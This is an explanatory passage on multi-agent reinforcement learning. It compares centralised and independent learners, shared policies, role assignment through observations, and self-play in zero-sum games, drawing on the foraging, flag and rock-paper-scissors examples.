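Adding agents does not always make specification harder. The number of possible combinations of actions grows with the number of controls, so a single agent with the same controls has the same problem. If seven agents each controlled one joint of a seven-joint robot arm, with 11 settings per joint, each would choose from 11 actions, whereas a single agent controlling the whole arm would choose from about 19.5 million combinations. The seven agents would, however, have to learn to work together.

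*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* compares the two approaches in the foraging game, with two agents on an 11-by-11 grid. Either agent could collect one item alone, but the other item needed both. A central learner had to explore 36 joint actions in each state, while separate learners had to explore only six each. Over 50 training runs, the separate learners improved faster, and both approaches eventually found the best solution, which took 13 steps. Both agents could observe the whole grid, and neither risked a large penalty by trying to cooperate. In a task more like the climbing game, the separate learners might have settled on a worse solution.

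If the agents are alike, they can also share one policy. The designer then specifies one set of observations and actions for the whole team, and every agent's experience trains the same network. Yu and colleagues did this in all their tasks with identical agents and found that it made learning more efficient. Panait and Luke note that sharing a policy greatly reduces the number of behaviours to search through, but may not suit a task that needs specialists, such as scouts and carriers.

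Agents that share a policy can still take different roles if their observations distinguish them. In the two-site example, two agents with the same policy and identical observations cannot reliably split up. Their best policy is for each to go to X with probability 62.5%, which earns the team an average of 12.25 points. If each agent also observes its own number, the policy can send agent 1 to X and agent 2 to Y for 16 points, closing the interface gap of 3.75 points.

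Adding an agent can reduce conflict. Devlin and Kudenko increased the number of flags to 12 and added a third agent that started in the middle. Fewer flags were then at a similar distance from two agents, so the agents with separate plans learned to divide the work. They did about as well as the two-agent team had, but agents without any plan did significantly worse than before.

The strongest counterexample is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The rules already define winning, so the designer has a reward that matches the task metric. Each player's expected result is the same in every equilibrium, so the players cannot get stuck in a poor equilibrium as they can in the climbing game. When a learner plays against itself, its opponent also becomes harder to beat as the learner improves. Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way, without anyone having to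 design a series of exercises.

Even with a ready-made reward, training can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, its opponent learns to play paper, and the first player then learns to play scissors. Beating the latest opponent therefore doesn't prove that an agent has improved, so the designer also has to test it against a range of other opponents. The designer must still decide what the players should observe and how often they should act.
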